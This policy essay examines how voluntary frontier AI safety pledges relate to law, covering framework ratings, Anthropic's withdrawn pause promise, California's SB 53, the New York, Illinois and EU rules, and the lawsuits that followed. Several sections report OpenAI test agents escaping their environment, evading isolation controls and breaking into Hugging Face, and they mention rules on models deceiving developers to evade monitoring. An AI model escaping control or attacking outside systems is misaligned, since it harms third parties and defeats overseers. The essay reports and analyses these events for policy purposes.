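A company can fully keep a weak promise, so the strength of the commitments in its framework also matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI developers' risk management. It used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

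A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Best practice of all twelve companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies also have the least excuse. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of advanced AI, but banks and airlines have had internal auditors for decades. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. The six companies that signed the White House accord have now promised internal checks,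 external audits and board oversight, which directly address this weakness.

Other gaps are in the promises themselves. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depend on words like "severe", which the frameworks don't define in measurable terms. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions, including whether to pause development. If a framework says the company may consider a pause when a model poses a severe risk, the company could discuss a pause briefly, release the model anyway, and still have kept its promise.

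The percentages make the scores look more certain than they are. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, was also the lead author of the standard used to score the companies, and a different standard would have produced different scores. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that a company may do more or less than its document describes. Low scores are also expected in a field this young. But the comparison between companies does not depend much on the choice of industry benchmark, and it shows that most frameworks omit commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

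### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

Both studies relied on documents, so neither could show how a company behaves when keeping a promise hurts its business. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 provides some evidence, but it is mixed.

In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra over the model's possible cyber abilities. On 28 September, according to Rugaber and colleagues, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model. Delays like these cost money and give competitors time, so they are better evidence of commitment than a published policy.

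But in July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier. The emails reportedly showed executives calling for faster model testing, which then took place without adequate security checks. The 2023 commitments included testing models for dangerous cyber abilities but did not mention the danger that a model might attack somebody during a test. The September accord was the first of the joint pledges to promise controls against unintended hacking.

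OpenAI scored highest of the sixteen companies in the study of the White House commitments. That score is consistent with the evidence above because the study covered only the period up to the end of 2024. But it shows that a good public record reveals little about decisions inside a company. Outsiders learned of the ignored warnings from leaked emails, and they know of the pauses mainly because OpenAI announced them.

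### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

A company that writes its own safety framework can also change it. When Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, it promised to pause training whenever its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. With narrow exceptions, this promise did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026.

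Anthropic gave several reasons. If one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The science was also less clear than the company had hoped, and tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. This made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. Some safeguards planned for future models, such as security against the most capable governments, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Governments had also been slow to act.

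The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, mainly if it has a significant lead over its competitors and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

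In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies backed up Anthropic's account, writing that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing all frontier AI development at once. Signatories included Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

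Critics reply that a promise to stop is most useful when competitors keep going, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. If every developer will pause only when the others do, none of them will go first. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, found the change understandable but worried that without clear thresholds for when a company must stop, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. The withdrawal also makes other voluntary promises less credible. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it backed out as the models were becoming powerful enough for the promise to matter.

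The effect of one company pausing alone depends partly on its lead. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest competitor and pauses for six. The most advanced models stop improving for about three months, until the competitor catches up, and then the competitor leads for the other three. A pause by a developer with no lead would not slow the frontier at all. Anthropic's remaining promise follows this logic, which is sound as an argument about competition between developers.

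The argument is weaker when applied to Anthropic's own models. If a company cannot prevent the theft of a dangerous model or control what the model does, building it adds a danger even if a competitor has built something similar. A clothing brand could not justify using an unsafe factory by pointing out that other brands would buy the shirts if it left. The brand would have a better case if leaving made the factory more dangerous. Anthropic makes roughly that claim, which nobody has been able to test, about its own absence from the frontier.

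Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made its safeguards depend on its competitors. In April 2025, it added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

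Stelling and colleagues found other revisions that had made frameworks less specific or less demanding without a clear justification. Some revisions are sensible, because companies wrote the early frameworks before anyone had much experience with these risks. But unless a company publishes and explains its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is fixing a mistake or weakening a commitment. Stelling and colleagues also warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. If one company lowers its safeguards, a second can argue that lowering its own adds little extra risk, and a third can cite both to justify doing the same.

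## Which frontier AI pledges are already law?

In California, large AI developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, whose main duties start in 2027 or 2028. The European Union goes further and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever they have promised. None of the three state laws makes a developer promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. In California, a developer that includes such a promise in its framework must keep it, but can later remove it from the framework.

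### How voluntary frameworks became a statute

California first tried a stronger measure, Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, describes the shutdown requirement as one of the bill's most controversial parts. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

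Newsom then commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency as a starting point, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. An analysis by the California Legislature lists three campaign groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In July 2025 legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators, but they removed it from the final text. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill also lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

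The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, openly builds on voluntary practice. The legislature noted in its opening findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". German ministers had made a similar argument for their supply chain law, though they had a government survey to support it.

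| What developers had promised or were already doing | What SB 53 requires of large developers |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Write, publish, implement and comply with one |
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Describe how they define thresholds and test for them |
| Apply safeguards when a model crosses a threshold | Describe how they apply safeguards, then do so |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Describe their security practices, then follow them |
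| Let outsiders test models | Describe how they use outside testers, and disclose how far outsiders were involved with each new model |
| Publish capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations | Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results with each new model |
| Halt development if risks stay too high | Nothing, unless the company's own framework includes it |

CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where bills that mirrored existing industry practice became law and the strictest ones failed. Britain's reporting duty on slavery also followed this pattern. Such a law requires little of the leading companies. It mainly affects those that lag behind or might later be tempted to drop the practice.

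### Who SB 53 covers

Under the act, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Only large developers must have a framework, but smaller ones must still publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, because a fixed amount of computing power is a crude measure of what a model can do.

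The framework has to cover only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Thousands of separate frauds would fall outside the definition, however much the victims lost in total. The White House commitments of 2023 were broader and included research on discrimination and privacy.

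### What a company must publish and follow

A framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics. Besides those in the table, the topics include responding to serious incidents, internal governance, and risks from models the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

Under SB 53, the company chooses what its framework commits it to. Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model helps a beginner as much as an expert could. The developer breaks the law if it releases a model without the test, and breaks it again if it claims to have run the test. But it could have set a much higher threshold for adding safeguards, and nothing in SB 53 lets the state lower that threshold.

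The developer can also drop the test. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. SB 53 would therefore allow a change like Anthropic's in February 2026, when the company withdrew its promise to pause, as long as the developer explained it. This still improves on a purely voluntary policy, since Stelling and colleagues found developers weakening their frameworks without a clear justification.

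A large developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk for each new model it makes available to others. For models it uses internally, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. The public cannot obtain these summaries, because the act exempts them from California's public records law.

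### False statements, incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. When Marc Kasky sued Nike under a general consumer law, he had to show that the company's statements about its factories were commercial speech. SB 53 addresses safety claims directly, but members of the public like Kasky cannot enforce the ban.

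Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act counts four kinds of event as critical:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, or gains unauthorised access to them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
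- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

This list worked poorly in its first major test. Pho reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state took the view that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and the losses were far below $1 billion. The attack came closest to the fourth kind of event, because the agents had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. But that kind also requires deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it is arguable whether the attack involved either. The list was meant to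 give the state early warning, but it mostly requires reports after people have been hurt. Wiener argues that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

The act also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish or gag an employee who reports concerns to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give those who use it monthly updates on the company's response. An employee can sue over retaliation, and once they show that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

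But these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. "Illusion" is a little strong, because California's general whistleblower law still covers everyone else. That law protects people who report violations of the law, though, and building a dangerous model may not be illegal. An engineer outside the safety team who reports such a danger therefore has less protection than a safety team member who does the same.

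### Penalties and the first alleged breach

Large developers can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents or failure to follow the framework. Only the state's attorney general can ask a court to impose it. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes, so the maximum penalty matters only if violations add up or the publicity is damaging.

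The first public accusation that a company had violated the law came a month after it took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

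OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on proxy measures. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

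Before 2026, this dispute would have been about OpenAI's reputation, but now the company could face a penalty if Calvin's reading is right. The complaint would have had little basis, though, if OpenAI had rewritten the passage before the release and published its reasons. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, made a similar point when he criticized "how low the floor SB 53 sets".

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but the claims reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) are for unfair competition and public nuisance, which rest on older, broader law.

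### Could a court find a framework inadequate?

France's vigilance law also makes a large company write, publish and carry out its own plan. But French companies must take reasonable measures to identify risks and prevent serious harm, so judges can compare the plan with the risks and decide that it falls short. The Paris court did this when it ordered La Poste to draw up a more specific risk map and TotalEnergies to cover its customers' emissions in its plan.

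SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each of ten topics. A California court can ask whether the framework covers all ten, whether the company followed it, and whether the company's public statements were true. The court has little basis for deciding that a threshold is too high or a safeguard too weak.

As a result, vague wording has opposite effects under the two laws. La Poste lost because its plan was too general, whereas in California a general framework is safer for the company because it is harder to violate. The act gives companies a new reason to keep phrases such as "may consider", which Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks.

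The laws also differ in who can enforce them. The union SUD PTT could take La Poste to court itself, and workers dismissed by Yves Rocher's subsidiary won compensation. The Midas Project could only publish its complaint and hope the attorney general would act. People harmed by a model cannot sue under SB 53, though they keep their rights under other laws.

France's Constitutional Council struck out the fines in the vigilance law because parliament had not defined the duty precisely enough. California's approach has an advantage here because, under SB 53, the company's own framework defines much of the duty, so a company that ignores a clear promise can hardly claim that it didn't know what the law required. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, the act greatly raises obligation but leaves the company to provide most of the precision.

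The state may still be able to demand more, because the act penalises a company that fails to publish "a compliant document", and the attorney general could argue that a few empty sentences on each topic do not comply. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make. The report defends the basic design, arguing that the law should first make companies produce evidence the state can check, because companies have much of the expertise and AI changes so quickly that detailed rules might soon be wrong. This is a good reason not to write technical thresholds into a statute, but a weaker reason for denying courts the power to reject a framework that no competent developer would consider adequate.

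### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was more demanding than SB 53 when it passed the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences minor but meaningful.

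New York's act differs from California's mainly in how quickly developers must report a safety incident, which is within 72 hours rather than 15 days. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but CSIS notes that it lacks whistleblower protections. KPMG (2026) adds that New York, unlike California, exempts universities doing academic research. The act takes effect in January 2027.

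New York's legislature had also passed a requirement for outside audits, but it was dropped during negotiations over the final text. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, does require large developers to have an independent auditor check every year whether they follow their frameworks. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the technology industry lobbied fiercely against the law, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in.

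An annual audit fills a gap in SB 53, under which California's attorney general depends on whistleblowers, watchdogs and the company's own reports to learn of a breach. But the Illinois auditor checks the company only against its own standards. If a company's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, the company can pass the audit without one. Akerman, a law firm, compares the law to American securities rules, which make companies disclose risks and leave investors to judge them. The comparison works less well for AI because investors can refuse to buy shares, but victims of a cyberattack have no say in which model is used against them.

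Companies have time to prepare for Illinois's frontier AI law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the whistleblower rules and a duty to file information with the state start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start in January 2028. A similar delay gave opponents of the EU's due diligence directive time to cut it back.

*Regulating the Frontier* (John Bailey, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three state laws and concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the states intended the laws as a coordinated set. The laws have in turn begun to shape voluntary policy. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*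 describes a voluntary "Frontier Governance Framework" designed expressly to meet all three states' requirements.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its own duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", rather than starting from company frameworks. The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. Providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

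The EU also defines risk more broadly than the state laws do. CSIS points out that those laws concentrate on mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, while the EU includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation.

Because the AI Act's duties are general, the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. A developer that follows the Code's safety chapter writes a framework, decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and goes ahead with a model only if the risk stays within that level. The developer also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The rule on acceptable risk is the closest any of these regimes comes to the Seoul promise not to develop or release a model whose risks are too high, although the developer still proposes the level.

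Signing the Code is voluntary, but the act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the act, though signing does not guarantee that the Commission will find it compliant. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other adequate means and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. When the Code appeared in July 2025, most of the leading Western developers signed, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

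The Code therefore spells out a general duty in the AI Act, somewhat as the UN Guiding Principles do for France's law. A developer that withdraws from the Code loses a convenient way to prove compliance but is still bound by the act. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer that deletes a promise from its framework is no longer bound by it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

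No fine under these powers had become public by early December, but a fine within four months would have been remarkably fast. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first formal case, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. Germany's experience with its supply chain regulator suggests that how strict the AI Act is in practice will depend heavily on how many people the AI Office can assign to it.

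| Law | Duty to disclose | Duty to act | Enforcement by a public authority | Civil liability to those harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Partly. Large developers must follow their own frameworks. | Yes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. | No new liability |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | Partly, as in California | Yes. The attorney general can seek penalties, and a new office will oversee developers. | No new liability |
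| Illinois (in stages from 2027) | Yes | Partly, as in California, with a yearly audit | Yes, by the state | No new liability |
| EU AI Act | Yes, mostly to the Commission | Yes. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks. | Yes. The Commission can order changes and impose fines. | No new liability |

None of the four laws gives people harmed by a frontier model a new right to compensation. Germany also left civil liability out of its supply-chain law, and Omnibus I removed it at EU level.

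### Will Washington override the states?

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026) reports that two attempts in Congress to override the states had failed by April 2026.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states whose laws his administration considers onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the constitution or a federal statute. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard that would replace state laws. The administration's interest in safety grew in April, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find software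 vulnerabilities on its own. Officials briefly considered requiring government review before release, but the June order made the review voluntary.

The states prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers meet certain duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. California allows this for incident reports, provided the federal standard is at least roughly as strict as its own.

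In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, published an outline for a federal frontier AI law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that such a law would help only if it replaced the state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. This argument is fairly weak for the three existing laws, which are so similar that one framework can largely satisfy them all.

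It will be stronger if California moves ahead alone. On 18 November Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, emergency power to shut AI systems down and a cap on AI that improves itself (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). On 7 December state legislators introduced several bills. In *RTFB*, a close reading of two of them, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judges that AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. The other, SB 27, would limit the computing power developers can use for AI research and could cap how fast their models advance. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) also reports a proposal to station independent auditors inside the companies.

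Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Bills that the current Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January, including the House AI bill H.R. 9925, will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

A federal law could extend the states' duties nationwide, or it could stop states from adding stricter ones, as Omnibus I did in Europe. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their duties, American developers would again be free to ignore their own frameworks at home, though the AI Act would still bind them in Europe.

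## What would make the remaining AI pledges binding?

In the United States, four of the developers' most important promises are still wholly or partly voluntary: minimum safeguards, independent audits, government testing before release, and halting development when the risks are too high. The state laws make large developers follow their own frameworks, but a developer can lower its standards by rewriting its framework.

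| Promise | Why it is still voluntary | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safeguards | Each developer chooses its own. Only the EU requires developers to reduce serious risks whatever they have promised. | A minimum that a legislature or regulator sets |
| Independent audits | Six companies promised them in September 2026. Illinois will require them from 2028, but only against the company's own standards. | An auditor who can judge whether the standards are good enough |
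| Government testing before release | Developers can decline. | A duty to submit models, and a power to delay their release |
| Halting development | Developers set their own conditions, or none, and can change them. | Conditions that a developer can't change alone |

On government testing, Washington has done roughly the opposite of what Berlin did on supply chains. The German coalition said it would legislate if companies fell short, whereas the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licences or permits in Executive Order 14409. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, the order asks companies to submit unreleased models for review up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Congress could still make such tests mandatory.

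### A shock without a ready bill

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of the escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

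Investigators reacted quickly. California opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Federal Trade Commission and the EU's AI Office demanded information from both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also caused incidents. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents.

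The attack did not lead to federal legislation. Ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed it, President Trump and six companies signed the "morally binding" accord. Duball reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. French campaigners had a draft bill ready when Rana Plaza collapsed, but the most obvious draft in Washington was already out of date. California was better prepared because its legislators had been arguing about stricter rules since 2024, and they introduced new bills less than five months after the attack.

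The shock was also much milder than Rana Plaza, since nobody is known to have died or been injured. A worse incident would put more pressure on legislators, but waiting for one is a poor strategy. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* gives the example of the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, which collapsed in 1911, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. The paper points out that a society can learn this way only if it survives the first failure.

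### What the lawsuits ask courts to enforce

Three lawsuits in San Francisco rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, the statute Marc Kasky used against Nike. The statute lets a court stop a business practice that is unfair, misleading or illegal under another law.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September 2026. Duball calls the case a class action, but Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST represents itself. It is not seeking damages. LASST mainly argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

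As a private plaintiff, LASST must show a loss of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it cites dozens of hours that its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the attack. LASST must also meet the "knowingly" requirement. A California law in force since January 2026 bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST probably still has to prove that people at OpenAI knew what was happening or chose not to know.

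On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Three are building or releasing AI that improves itself, AI that matches or exceeds humans in general, and systems that pose catastrophic risks. The other two are releasing systems that hack outsiders and systems that can escape their developers' control.

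The plaintiffs also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger or obstruct the community. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they also want to bar AI systems from directing research into such models on their own.

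California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later, also for unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it had since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

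| Case | Legal duties | Role of the companies' own statements |
|---|---|---|
| LASST v. OpenAI | Not to break computer crime law or compete unfairly | Small. The case is mostly about what the agents did. |
| Four non-profits v. five developers | Not to compete unfairly or cause a public nuisance | Executives' warnings serve as evidence that they knew of the danger. |
| California v. OpenAI | Not to compete unfairly or cause a public nuisance | Central to one part. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety assurances were misleading. |

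Voluntary promises matter most in California's case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. Like Nike's claims about its factories, these statements were about the company's existing practices, so a court can check them against the facts. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise. If it succeeds, a California developer could be liable for testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, even if it had never mentioned safety. That would come close to setting a binding minimum for safeguards, though judges would have to define it case by case.

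The non-profits use executives' statements differently, to help show that the companies foresaw the danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's filing for a share sale, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe involving AI. But a forecast is not a commitment, and a ruling that relied heavily on such statements would lead executives to stop giving candid warnings, which are useful to the public.

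The non-profits' request for a freeze may be too broad for a court to grant, because a judge would need a way to tell whether a new model is "more capable" than an old one. The appeal court in The Hague could not find a defensible figure for Shell's emissions cuts, and emissions are much easier to measure than capability.

Promises could also matter if someone sued for negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force because American courts use them to judge what reasonable care requires. Matching the rest of the industry is not always enough. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for failing to provide a working radio receiver, although few tugs had one, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A developer that relaxed its safeguards because competitors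 had weaker ones could lose on the same reasoning. But a negligence claim requires an injured claimant, and Hugging Face, the obvious one, had not sued by the time LASST did.

A state can also bargain for a binding promise. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it needed clearance from Bonta's office, and the agreement they signed required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a POLITICO report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in happened anyway, so requiring a review committee does not guarantee safe tests. A settlement of the current case could impose more specific duties, but only on OpenAI.

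A lawsuit may already have influenced a decision by OpenAI to halt development. In June, the Florida Attorney General's Office sued the company under a state law against deceptive trade practices, over its statements about ChatGPT. In September, the office asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny cites a statement by OpenAI to Reuters that the company paused training its most capable models after this filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. OpenAI also had its own safety reasons to pause, so the timing does not prove that the filing caused the pause. No court had required it, and OpenAI can resume training when it judges its safeguards sufficient.

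### Campaigners and voters

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. By their count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, when a reputation for safety is worth a lot of money. The statement may make other developers hesitate before withdrawing a promise.

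It is weaker as a step towards law. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They could agree that Anthropic had not lived up to its reputation, but probably not on what every developer should have to do. The French campaign, by contrast, brought together groups that all supported the same bill.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, and Swenson (2026) notes in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the party has stressed the need to regulate AI. The publication Transformer found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favouring safety rules did well. It judged strong federal legislation much more likely than before, although AI as an issue seemed to have decided few races.

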